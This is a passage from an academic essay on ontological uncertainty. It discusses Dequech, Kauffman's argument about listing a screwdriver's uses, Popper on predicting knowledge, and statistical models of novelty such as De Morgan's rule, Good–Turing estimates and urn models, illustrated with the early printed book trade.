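These beliefs can't both be right, since every ball is red or black and the two probabilities must add up to 1. The experiment shows that people care about both how likely a result seems and how good their information is. But as with Knight's urn, the missing information exists, and a bettor can list all 101 possible mixtures, from no red balls to 100.

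Dequech uses "fundamental uncertainty" for situations in which some relevant information does not exist when people decide, because it concerns a future they have yet to create. Waiting may help someone who faces ambiguity, such as a person betting on an urn with unknown contents, since the contents may be revealed before the bet. Under fundamental uncertainty, some information will not be available before the decision, however long people wait.

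People can't know this future partly because their own decisions help create it. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, treats the possible "states of the world" as independent of what anyone does. This is reasonable for a bet on the balls in an urn, because the bet doesn't change them. But Manuzio's decision to publish small books helped create the trade whose future he would have needed to know.

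Fundamental uncertainty is close to Lane and Maxfield's concept, and Dequech also emphasizes events that nobody can yet imagine, but his examples fit that description less strictly. He argues that no machine could have determined in advance whether someone would invent the airplane, the television or the computer. That may be true, but people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. The airplane is therefore an example of an undecided outcome, but not of one that nobody could have imagined.

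Dequech also argues that fundamental uncertainty comes in degrees and is not complete ignorance. A printer with a contract for paper knows what he has agreed to pay for it, whatever happens in the book trade. Central banks that lend to other banks in a crisis make some financial disasters less likely. Because of such institutions, we can say that people know more in one situation than in another. But we cannot say what fraction of the relevant information they have, because there is no complete body of information to compare it with.

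Dequech's 2011 typology of uncertainty combined the distinction between ambiguity and fundamental uncertainty with two others. Uncertainty is "weak" when people have a single, fully reliable set of probabilities and "strong" when they do not. It is "substantive" when they lack information and "procedural" when they have the information but can't work out what follows from it. Someone who knows every rule of chess but not the best move faces procedural uncertainty, as does a mathematician with an unproved conjecture. This helps explain why a discovery can be astonishing without involving anything new in the world.

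### Why surprise is a poor guide

Suppose a host has n possible guests and a list of rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Each rule gives three conditions, and the host must meet at least one. The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies every rule, a problem computer scientists call 3-SAT. The host could check every guest list, but there are 2ⁿ of them, so each additional guest doubles the work.

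In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how much any shortcut could help. It states that there is some number c greater than zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least about

2^(cn)

steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its AI models, that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new method takes about

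2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows. For any c that a defender of the hypothesis might choose, the new exponent therefore eventually falls below cn.

Experts had not expected this. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists could not be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but were unlikely to disprove it soon. Refuting the original hypothesis refutes the stronger version too. Gasarch and two colleagues had just published a book covering results that depend on these hypotheses, and Fortnow called it "badly timed". *The Sky Has Fallen in Computer Science* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, reports that Sébastien Bubeck called the refutation the biggest surprise in 20 years. Bubeck is a researcher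 at OpenAI, which produced the result, so he had some reason to promote it.

Yet the hypothesis was already false when Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it, and the new method would have worked in 1999 if anyone had thought of it. Anyone who understood the hypothesis could also understand the possibility that it was false. Mathematicians' ignorance was not ontological uncertainty, because the question already had an answer that they could put into words.

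Surprise at the same mathematical fact also varies between observers. The refutation astonished Bubeck, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reacted more calmly. He heard about it from his students after months of other mathematical results by AI, and compared it to another course in an "endless buffet" (Aaronson, 2026).

The mathematics surprised Fortnow, and so did the fact that AI had done it. In 2022 he had written that computer science was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had "failed to imagine" AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. Unlike the truth about 3-SAT, these models did not exist in 2022, and whether anyone would build them so soon was still open. But "AI will find proofs" was already a clear sentence in 2022, so people could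 have named this possibility then.

A new kind of thing can also appear without surprising anyone much. A townsman who read the Mainz firm's printed advertisement in 1469 may just have gone to the inn to look at the books. By 1540, when a few authors were earning a living from their writing, their neighbors had presumably had years to get used to the idea. A researcher who identified ontological uncertainty by reports of astonishment would miss gradual changes like these and would wrongly include a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

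### Three meanings of the same term

Engineers sometimes use "ontological uncertainty" to mean gaps in a model. In their work on the safety of self-driving cars, Gansch and Adee define it as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system" (*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, 2023).

Gansch and Adee illustrate the difference with an imaginary universe that seems to contain only two planets. If each planet behaves like a point mass, Newton's laws predict the orbits exactly. If the planets are lumpy, the predictions will be slightly off, and the modelers can improve them by learning how the mass is distributed. They call this epistemic uncertainty. If the planets then move in a way that contradicts the model because a third planet is pulling on them, the uncertainty was ontological.

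The third planet existed before anyone noticed it, and the modelers already had the concept of a planet, so by both tests this is ignorance of an existing fact. An existing thing can also leave traces that lead people to it. Neptune's gravity pulled Uranus off its predicted path, which led astronomers to find Neptune in 1846. Future professions and industries had no such effect on Manuzio's sales figures.

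Gansch and Adee suggest that surprise at new behavior can help to distinguish ontological from epistemic uncertainty, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. They propose measuring the surprise by conditional entropy, which is the average amount of information about a system, S, that is still missing for someone who has a model of it, M:

H(S|M) = −Σ p(s, m) log p(s|m)

The sum runs over the possible states s of the system and m of the model. To calculate it, the modelers need a list of those states and their probabilities. If they have never thought of a third planet, they can't include its positions in the sum. Someone who already knew about the planet could do the calculation, but wouldn't need it to discover that the planet was missing from the model.

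Their category is still useful to a carmaker, which needs to know about anything on the road that its model leaves out. Some of these things already exist, such as a rare animal, and the carmaker can discover them by watching cars in use. Others will be new, such as a type of vehicle invented after the car goes on sale. Only the new ones could be cases of ontological uncertainty in Lane and Maxfield's sense, and only if nobody could have described them when the engineers built the model.

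Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, give the term another meaning. They study a system in which several AI programs work with doctors to interpret ultrasound scans of the heart. They call uncertainty ontological when it comes from the system or its surroundings and would remain even if people had complete information. Their examples include random noise in the scans, changes in the software's structure while it runs, and the interaction between a cardiologist and the AI, whose result nobody can work out by studying either alone. Once an event has happened, they treat any remaining doubt about it as a matter of knowledge, caused, for example, by poor records.

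This definition covers any matter that is still open, even if the possible outcomes are easy to name. The next spin of a roulette wheel would count as ontologically uncertain, although a player can list every result. Gansch and Adee put such randomness in a separate category, "aleatory" uncertainty. The same case can therefore count as ontological uncertainty under one of the three definitions but not under another.

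| Whose definition | Next roulette spin | Third planet missing from a model | Protestant smuggling, as seen from 1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and Maxfield | No | No | Yes |
| Gansch and Adee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

All three definitions can cover the smuggling, but they differ in ways that are easy to overlook. A model of the book trade drawn up in 1501 would have left the smuggling out, as Gansch and Adee's definition requires. The smuggling also depended on decisions that people had not yet made, as Zhang and colleagues' definition requires. But evidence that better monitoring reduces ontological uncertainty in a self-driving car does not show that it would have helped Manuzio. Nor can we conclude that nobody can list the outcomes from proof that some noise is irreducible.

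### Is "ontological" the wrong word?

One objection is that the term "ontological uncertainty" makes no sense, because only someone with beliefs can be uncertain. If nobody were wondering about the future, it might still be open, but it would not be uncertain. On this view, all uncertainty is epistemic, a matter of what people know, and the word "ontological" wrongly treats it as a feature of the world.

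The objection is right that uncertainty needs someone to have it, but "ontological" can describe what that person is uncertain about, just as "financial" in "financial worry" describes what the worry is about. Manuzio was uncertain about what would come to exist. Dequech similarly treats the openness of the economy and the limits of what people can know about it as counterparts, and later describes the two as strongly entwined (Dequech 2004).

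This answer shows that the term is coherent, but it would also justify the engineers' usage, since the modelers' mistake about the third planet was a mistake about what exists. To defend the narrower concept, we can imagine someone in 1501 who knew every fact about the world then and could work out every mathematical proof. This person would have known about the plague bacterium, the contents of any urn and whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Unless the present fixes the future, they would not have known what peddlers would be carrying in 1540, because that depended on what people had yet to do. They would not have known the result of the next spin of a roulette wheel either, but they could have listed the possible results.

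Ontological uncertainty could also be called ignorance of kinds of things that do not exist yet. Investigation could not have removed that ignorance in 1501. With another year of research, Manuzio could have learned more about his readers, his rivals and the price of paper. He might even have heard of Martin Luther, who was seventeen and had just entered university, but there was no Protestant movement for him to discover.

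## Whether future uses can be listed in advance

Nobody in 1501 could have listed Protestant book smuggling as a future use, but one case doesn't show that every list of future uses must have gaps. Kauffman, the philosopher Karl Popper and Lane each gave a general reason to think that every list must. Kauffman's claim is the boldest, because he applies it even to a screwdriver.

### The uses of a screwdriver

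Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. People can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint, stab someone, wedge a door open, tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The number of uses is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, whereas whole numbers do.
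3. Therefore no algorithm, or procedure with fixed rules, can list all the uses.
4. Nor, in general, can an algorithm find a new use.

A year later, in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, Kauffman (2014) called the number of uses infinite instead of indefinite. Being infinite would not be enough to show that uses cannot be listed. There are infinitely many positive whole numbers, yet starting at 1 and repeatedly adding 1 will eventually reach any of them. "Indefinite" is the better word if it means that nobody has settled what counts as a separate use, for example whether opening a can of varnish is a different use from opening a can of paint.

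Kauffman also tells a story about the tractor, though he says it may not be true. Engineers mounted a huge engine block on a chassis, the frame that supports a vehicle, and the chassis broke. They tried larger chassis, which also broke. Then one engineer noticed that the engine block was big and rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

### The adjacent possible

Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things that could come about next, given what exists now. He takes an example from a 2011 newspaper report about a man in Tokyo who had a tiny apartment, 2,000 books and a new baby. The man scanned his books into his iPad and sold the paper copies. Then he started a business doing the same for other people, for a share of the sale price. Apple had helped make this business possible without intending to.

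Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make a similar claim about living things and contrast biology with physics. To predict the paths of seven billiard balls, a physicist needs their positions and speeds, the edges of the table and the laws of motion. Before calculating anything, the physicist can describe every state the balls could be in, a set called the phase space. The laws and the starting conditions then entail the paths, as premises entail a conclusion.

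In evolution, Longo and colleagues argue, the phase space itself keeps changing. Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish stay at one depth. By their account, it developed from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside one. Natural selection favored the bladder because it helped fish float, not because worms could live in it. The bladder makes such a worm possible, which Longo and colleagues call "enablement", but doesn't cause it to evolve, because the necessary mutations may never occur. They conclude that no law entails the course of evolution, and that we don't even know what *can* happen.

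To support this, they ask whether anyone could name every existing human feature that might acquire a new function over the next three million years. They expect everyone to say no. They argue that nobody can name all the environments in which humans might live, say which features would matter there, or know when the list was complete. This is plausible, but it comes closer to restating the claim than proving it.

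### All uses and any given use

Suppose L is a list of uses that somebody could write today, and u is a future use. The claim that every list is incomplete is

∀L ∃u (u ∉ L)

which means that for every list, there is some use missing from it. A stronger claim is

∃u ∀L (u ∉ L)

which means that there is some use missing from every list. Whole numbers show the difference. Any list that a person can finish writing leaves out some whole numbers, but there is no whole number that has to be left out, since the person can always add it.

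The screwdriver argument supports at most the weaker claim. Ontological uncertainty requires something like the stronger claim, that nobody could have stated a certain outcome in advance, such as the Protestant smuggling. Under either claim, people may still foresee some new uses. In the tractor example, an engineer could have found the new use by measuring each part of the machine to see whether it was strong enough to carry the rest.

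This also casts doubt on Kauffman's conclusion that algorithms can't in general find new uses. That conclusion doesn't follow from their inability to list all uses. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without listing false ones too, yet a simple algorithm can produce new true statements forever: 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, and so on. A program that compared the stiffness of tractor parts could have suggested the engine block, even if it missed many other uses. The OpenAI model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow described, is also a computer program, and it found a method that experts had missed for decades.

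### Putting the uses in order

The lack of a natural order is not much of an obstacle either. The residents of a town have no natural order, but a clerk can list them alphabetically. We can do the same with descriptions of uses, putting shorter ones first. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible strings of 50 characters is

27⁵⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁷¹

One possible 50-character string is "tie it to a stick and spear a fish" followed by 16 spaces. Nearly all the other strings of that length are nonsense. An algorithm that listed every string in order of length would eventually write down every use that anyone could describe in English.

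This list would be useless, because the algorithm can't separate the strings that describe real uses from the rest. A Venetian who followed the same procedure in Italian in 1501 would eventually have written "peddlers will smuggle Protestant books" but could not have distinguished it from gibberish. A list counts as a list of possibilities only if its author understands the entries. The difficulty is therefore in knowing what the descriptions mean and which of them matter, not in generating them.

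Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems are to some extent "unpredictable but not unprestatable", meaning that nobody can predict what they will do, but the possibilities can be stated in advance. This is plausible for the texts a language model can write, since each is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary. But a list of all possible texts would not show what readers will do with them.

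In *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, Bugbee (2007) objects that Kauffman confuses predicting what a system will do with stating what it could do. Nobody can predict exactly when drops will fall from a chaotically dripping faucet, but we know that the answer will be a series of times and that the drops won't turn into elephants.

In his book *Investigations* (2000), Kauffman had also argued from very large numbers. He imagined a molecule made of 100 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰. If any collection of arrangements counts as a possible property of the molecule, the number of properties is

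2^(2¹⁰⁰)

This number has more than 10²⁹ digits, so no computer in the universe could go through all the properties. Bugbee replies that one sentence can still describe them all: each property is a set of strings of 100 zeros and ones.

Bugbee thinks the real difficulty in listing uses comes from purposes. Kauffman once wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in his living room table so that people who tripped over it wouldn't unplug the computer. The crack's distance from the socket is only a number, as is its distance from the moon, but nobody would have thought to list that the first distance could help solve Kauffman's problem.

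To save Kauffman's conclusion, Bugbee draws on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that possible properties form a continuum too rich for any collection of separate items to exhaust. Which properties we find depends partly on our questions and interests. If so, nobody could list all the properties of a living world or even of a billiard table, so this argument doesn't explain why evolution or innovation should be a special case. It also depends on Peirce's metaphysics, which Bugbee admits some readers will find hard to accept.

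### Is the impossibility logical, computational or practical?

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) gives the most precise answer to this question, though for idealized physical systems rather than tools. Any useful description of a system ignores some details. Two light switches, for example, have four possible states, but someone who cares only about the first switch can group these states into two pairs. Each way of grouping the states is a possible description of the system. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, including leaving them all separate, and ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

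If the number of states is finite, so is the number of groupings, and listing them all can be impossible only in practice, not in principle. The practical limits can still be severe. Kauffman calculates that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids once would take 10³⁹ times the lifetime of the universe, even if every particle in it took part. Palessandro accepts that a finite system can be impossible to describe in advance with the time, memory and energy available, but distinguishes this from a mathematical impossibility.

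If there are infinitely many states, most groupings of them will never have a description. A vocabulary that a finite procedure can generate yields no more descriptions than there are whole numbers, and an infinite set has more groupings than that. Palessandro warns that most groupings also have no apparent physical meaning. Those without descriptions matter even less for a list of future uses, because any use that people eventually put into words will have a finite description.

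Palessandro's other result concerns relevance. An endless row of numbered, hidden switches and one visible lamp can illustrate it. At each step, a mechanism can copy the setting of one switch to the lamp. To predict the lamp, an observer needs to know the setting of the next switch the mechanism will copy. If it copies the switches in order, every switch will matter at some point, and the observer can say so in advance.

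Now suppose the mechanism also runs an endless list of computer programs, giving each a little time in turn, and copies switch *n* only when program *n* finishes. Switch *n* will then matter if and only if program *n* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. An observer who waits long enough will find out that switch 17 matters if it ever does, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will.

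This is a computational impossibility, and it arises even though every switch already has a name. "Switch 17 will matter" is a clear sentence, so the observer faces truth uncertainty, not ontological uncertainty. The result also requires a system without limits, and it rules out only a method that works for every switch. Individual cases can still be easy, because it is sometimes obvious whether a program will finish.

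Network models of the brain begin with a fixed set of nodes, such as brain regions, so the modeler has to know at the start which parts matter. Pessoa (2024) argues in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* that this is generally impossible for biological systems, and recommends drawing on the adjacent possible. But a part that a model leaves out may have been there all along, in which case the modeler was ignorant of an existing fact.

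### Predicting tomorrow's knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argues that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow. The argument doesn't depend on the number of possibilities. We can't predict the growth of knowledge because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. If someone in 1400 had predicted Gutenberg's invention in full, explaining how to cast separate metal letters, lock them in a frame, ink them and press them onto paper, that person would have invented printing with movable type.

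This logical point applies only to the content of a discovery. Someone in 1400 could have predicted a cheaper way of copying books without knowing how it would work. Similarly, a person listing future uses may need to know only what people will be able to do, not how they will do it. Popper himself said that his argument still allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions.

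Popper's argument also doesn't show that any particular idea was impossible to think of earlier. If someone had thought of it earlier, it would have been part of what people knew then. The argument does give us a good reason to expect later knowledge to add to any list we write now.

Lane's two reasons were that people can combine a new artifact with too many others, and that its designers don't share its users' experience. Both are practical difficulties. In a household with 100 objects, a patient person could go through all 4,950 possible pairs, and a team could go through the 161,700 groups of three. Designers can interview users or hire them. For example, Manuzio could have asked a printer in Lyon how his small format might save paper.

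Designers can't interview members of a profession that does not exist yet. But the obstacle there is the profession's newness, which Lane's argument was supposed to help establish. His reasons explain why designers miss so many uses but don't show that anyone had to miss them.

### A model in which the vocabulary grows

Economists usually model knowledge by giving everyone the same fixed set of possible states. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, let the set grow. What is possible for person *i* at time *t* has three parts:

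Π_{i,t} = ⟨M_{i,t}, T_{i,t}, P_{i,t}⟩

P is the set of terms the person has for objects and qualities, T is the person's theory of causes and effects, and M is a model for making decisions that fits the theory. The adjacent possible is the next set of three, Π_{i,t+1}. The process is open-ended if the person keeps acquiring terms that were missing before:

P_{i,t+1} \ P_{i,t} ≠ ∅

A Venetian who learned the word "Protestant" in middle age would have had to revise T as well as P, because the old theory of who opposed the Church, and why, did not cover Protestants.

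Devereaux and Koppl deduce that a person's beliefs never entirely match what is true, and that people can "agree to disagree". The economist Robert Aumann had shown that rational people who start with the same probabilities can't do this if their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on. But common knowledge is generally impossible in an open-ended system, because people may not have the same "dictionary" of possible states.

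These results assume that new terms keep arriving, which is part of the definition of an open-ended system, and describe what follows. The definition is broader than Lane and Maxfield's concept because it gives each person a separate vocabulary. A roulette player who hears of 00 for the first time acquires a new term, though casinos have used it for years. Devereaux and Koppl describe the adjacent possible as unrealized but "imaginable", which suggests that somebody could name at least part of it beforehand.

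### Coarse descriptions

A complete list of future uses is easy to write if the entries are broad enough. Every use of a screwdriver either involves pressing it against something or does not, so two entries cover all the uses there will ever be. With *k* yes-or-no questions, an analyst can sort every use into at most 2^k groups, so three questions give at most eight. The entry "used as a lever" covers opening a can of paint and opening a container that nobody has designed yet.

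Such descriptions can be good enough to act on. A prison warden can decide to lock up the screwdrivers knowing only that they are hard, pointed and easy to hide. The warden doesn't need a list of the ways a prisoner might hurt someone with one, because those facts will remain true whatever the prisoners think of.

Every future use of a screwdriver will be either taxable or not taxable, but a tax official who wants to know which uses will be taxable in fifty years can't find out by examining the screwdriver, because future legislators will decide that. Coarse descriptions like "taxable" are much more helpful when the answer depends on something people can examine now than when it depends on laws, professions or standards that do not exist yet.

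People can also rule out some uses without listing the rest. This bears on a criticism in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, where Van der Merwe grants Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument but asks what determines which things are possible. Van der Merwe argues that it can't be the laws of nature, because Kauffman says that life evolves independently of them, or human intuition, because Kauffman says that people don't know what can happen. If nothing determines it, the adjacent possible could include flying spaghetti monsters and cannibal zombies.

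Kauffman could reply that the laws of physics exclude some things without determining which of the others will happen. This is reasonable, but it makes his position more modest. Manuzio could not have known what peddlers would carry in 1540, but he could have been sure that none would carry a ton of books on his back.

Kauffman is right that nobody can list every future use in enough detail for every decision. Some uses will depend on institutions and ideas that don't exist yet and that an object's present properties don't determine. But this doesn't make any particular use unforeseeable, so each has to be judged separately. A printer in 1501 could have worked out with a ruler that Manuzio's format would save paper, but he couldn't have predicted the Protestants by measuring the book.

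## What can be estimated about things that cannot be named

Statisticians have several ways of estimating how often new kinds of things appear, the oldest dating from 1838. A customs officer, for example, may be able to estimate how likely he is to find an unfamiliar book in a peddler's pack, even if he can't say which book it will be.

### De Morgan's problem

Suppose a man draws seven balls from a bag, putting each one back, and gets four red, two white and one blue. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for what he should expect next. If there are t possible colors, and color j has come up n_j times in N draws, the probability that it comes up next is

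(n_j + 1) / (N + t)

With three colors, this gives 5/10 for red, 3/10 for white and 2/10 for blue. These add up to 1, so the rule leaves no chance of a green ball. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, describes how the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan dealt with the problem. De Morgan wanted to allow for "sorts not yet come out", so he added one more category, which changes the probability for each known color to

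(n_j + 1) / (N + t + 1)

and gives a new color the remaining 1 / (N + t + 1). The man should now expect red with probability 5/11, white with 3/11, blue with 2/11 and something new with 1/11.

De Morgan didn't explain why the new category should get exactly this share. It is also unclear how anyone can assign probabilities to unknown outcomes. Zabell imagines a traveler in unfamiliar country who expects to see crows but comes across a giant panda. If the traveler had never conceived of such an animal, he couldn't have given it a probability beforehand.

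In Zabell's solution, the traveler can have beliefs about the pattern of repetitions without having any about pandas. Before he sees any animals, he can ask whether the third will belong to the same species as the first. The first three animals can form only five patterns, and De Morgan's rule gives each pattern a probability even if the traveler knows no species at the start.

| Pattern in the first three animals | Probability |
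|---|---|
| All of one species | 1/3 |
| First and second alike, third different | 1/6 |
| First and third alike, second different | 1/6 |
| Second and third alike, first different | 1/6 |
| All different | 1/6 |

The three patterns with one matching pair are equally likely because the rule does not depend on order. This is reasonable if conditions stay the same from one sighting to the next. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, calls such events "delabeled" because each thing is identified only by when it first appeared. People can still bet on these events. The traveler could bet that the third animal will be new to him, and the odds he accepts would show how likely he thinks that is.

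Zabell also shows that De Morgan's rule is less arbitrary than it looks. The mathematician John Kingman's general theory of these patterns leads to a family of rules with one adjustable number, θ, which determines how readily new kinds appear. De Morgan's rule is the case where θ is 1. This justifies the form of the rule, but the value of θ still has to come from experience or judgment.

### Kinds seen only once

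While breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing realized that it was useful to count how many kinds had turned up once, how many twice, and so on. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, developed the idea after the war. The best-known result, which dates from Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, is the Good–Turing estimate. If n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in N cases, then

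P(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a customs officer in 1530 opens 50 packs, each holding one kind of book. He finds 20 packs of prayer books, 12 of almanacs, nine of ballads, four of medical guides, two of published letters, and one each of puzzle books, law books and Protestant tracts. Three kinds have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next pack holds a kind he hasn't seen is about 3/50, or 6 percent.

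If the officer picked one of the 50 packs at random, he would recognise its contents from the other 49 unless it held the puzzle books, the law books or the tracts. The next pack has about the same chance of being unfamiliar if it comes from the same trade as the others, which is why the method works.

The estimate depends on how finely he sorts the books. If he counted the puzzle books as almanacs, only two kinds would have appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 4 percent. He therefore has to decide what counts as a new kind before he starts counting, and the right choice depends on what he wants to know.

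But the books missing from the officer's record may already be in other peddlers' packs. He would then be estimating how much he doesn't know about the existing trade, which isn't ontological uncertainty. The same is true of a well-known application that Zabell mentions, in which statisticians estimated how many words Shakespeare knew, because Shakespeare had already learned them all. For kinds that don't exist yet, we need a model of how new ones arise.

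### Two urns

The mathematician Fred Hoppe proposed such a model in 1984, and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) compares it with several others. Hoppe's urn starts with a single black ball of weight θ. Every colored ball has a weight of 1, and heavier balls are more likely to be drawn. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn and another is added. If the drawn ball was colored, the added ball has the same color. If it was black, the added ball has a color that has never been in the urn.

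Each draw adds one colored ball, so after t draws the balls weigh θ + t altogether. The chance that the next draw produces a new kind is therefore

θ / (θ + t)

With θ = 10, this chance is one half after ten draws and 1 percent after 990. Adding up the chances over all the draws gives the expected number of kinds so far, which is approximately

D(t) ≈ θ ln(1 + t/θ)

In this urn, new colors do not lead to further new colors. This makes it a poor model of the book trade, where printing led to the printed advertisement, and cheap small books led to a new profession of authors. Loreto and colleagues describe an "urn with triggering", designed to represent Kauffman's idea that each new thing makes others possible.

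The urn with triggering begins with a few balls, all of different colors and equal weight. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with ρ copies. If its color has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new color. The color just drawn is no longer waiting to be discovered, so the stock of undiscovered colors grows by ν. After t draws that have revealed D colors, there are about νD undiscovered colors among roughly ρt balls, as long as D is small compared with t. The chance of a new kind is then about

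νD / (ρt)

This means that a 1 percent increase in the number of draws raises the number of kinds by about ν/ρ percent. When ρ is greater than ν, the number of kinds therefore grows in proportion to

t^(ν/ρ)

If ν is greater than ρ, new kinds eventually arrive at a steady rate and never become rarer.

We can compare a Hoppe urn (θ = 10) with a triggering urn (ρ = 2, ν = 1), which is expected to produce about √t kinds in t draws.

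| Draws so far | Kinds in Hoppe's urn | Kinds in the urn with triggering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 32 |
| 3,400 | 58 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 76 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | 1,000 |

After 3,400 draws, Hoppe's urn and the urn with triggering have each produced about 58 kinds. Between draws 10,000 and 20,000, however, Hoppe's urn produces about 7 new kinds and the urn with triggering about 41. An observer who knew only the total after 3,400 draws could not tell the urns apart, and so could not forecast well. The observer would need to know when each kind had appeared, because new kinds become rarer much faster in Hoppe's urn.

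Schipper discusses a rule that lies between these models. After T draws that have revealed k kinds, the chance of another new kind is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. If α is 0, this is Hoppe's urn. A larger α makes each past novelty raise the chance of another. For example, suppose θ is 1 and someone has seen three kinds in four draws. The chance of a new kind on the next draw is 20 percent if α is 0 and 50 percent if α is one half. The evidence is the same in both cases, but α determines how much it counts.

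### How well the urns fit real data

Loreto and colleagues compared the models with the texts of Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, and with the tags that people gave to web pages on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. In each of these large collections, they counted how many different words or tags had appeared as the total number, t, grew. The number of different words grew roughly as t^0.45, and the number of different tags as t^0.78. Doubling the total therefore adds about 37 percent to the number of different words and about 72 percent to the number of different tags.

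Hoppe's urn can't produce such growth, because in the long run each doubling of the number of draws adds the same number of kinds instead of the same percentage. In an older model by Herbert Simon, new words arrive at a constant rate, which is too fast. Later researchers fixed this by adding the observed exponent to Simon's model as an assumption. The urn with triggering does better because the exponent follows from what happens at each draw.

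But this doesn't show that the urn describes how new things come into being. Loreto and colleagues point out that writers very rarely coin words. Most words had been in use for centuries before they first appeared in the Gutenberg collection. The same curve can also arise without triggering, if writers choose words at random from a fixed vocabulary in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Loreto and colleagues think this is close to how people write. They had also tested whether one novelty leads to another, which would be better evidence for triggering than the shape of the curve.

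The tags are a little closer to innovation, because users could make up any label. But a tag that was new to the site could be very old in the language. To estimate the rate of ontological novelty, researchers would need a record of when each kind of thing first existed anywhere, not just when it first appeared in their data.

### Predicted and unexpected combinations of technologies

American patent examiners used to label each invention with codes for the technologies it involved. Edison's light bulb, for example, had codes for carbon materials, for shaping the filament, for inert gas and for electric lamps. *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) looks for the first patent to combine each pair of codes and tests whether the combination was likely under a simple statistical model. The 438 codes form 95,703 possible pairs, and inventors had combined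 63,696 of them by 2015.

The model gave a pair a high score if both technologies were common and inventors used them in similar contexts, as they did with telegraphy and television. Kwon and colleagues ranked each year's pairs from 0 to 1 and counted a combination as expected if its score was above 0.68. Their counts divide the combinations into four groups.

| How the model rated the combination before it appeared | Number | Share |
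|---|---|---|
| Expected in advance and still expected the year before | 44,402 | 70% |
| Expected at some point, but no longer the year before | 9,131 | 14% |
| Never expected | 7,592 | 12% |
| Expected only just before it appeared | 2,571 | 4% |

Overall, 88 percent of the combinations had been expected at some point, but the test was easy to pass. A score above 0.68 means only that a pair ranked ahead of about two thirds of the others, and each pair had a new chance to reach that score every year. At any time, there were also about 20,000 expected pairs that nobody had combined. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the model made many false predictions and was poor at predicting timing.

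The 7,592 combinations that the model did not predict were not necessarily cases of ontological uncertainty either. A clerk with the list of codes could have written down all 95,703 pairs, including every one the model missed. Whether an inventor would combine two known technologies was a clear question, so this was truth uncertainty. The list itself was harder to foresee, since it includes nanotechnology, which no clerk could have listed when the records began in the nineteenth century. Kwon and colleagues say that their method can't detect combinations involving technologies outside the codes, so it misses a new technology until someone gives it a code.

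*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) applies a similar method to things and their properties. The analyst makes a table with a row for each known object and a column for each known property, and puts a cross wherever an object has a property. If someone later finds that a known object has another known property, the new cross will go in a cell that is now blank, so the analyst can search the blanks. In 1890, a table of electrical devices would have had a blank where the row for Hertz's instrument met the column for "carries messages", and Marconi later filled it.

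A table with many blanks gives little idea of which ones to try first, and Sinclair-Desgagné leaves open whether the method will be useful in practice. The method also can't identify new rows or columns. In 1501, someone could have filled every blank in a table of the Venetian book trade without adding a column for "Protestant".

### Leaving room for "something else"

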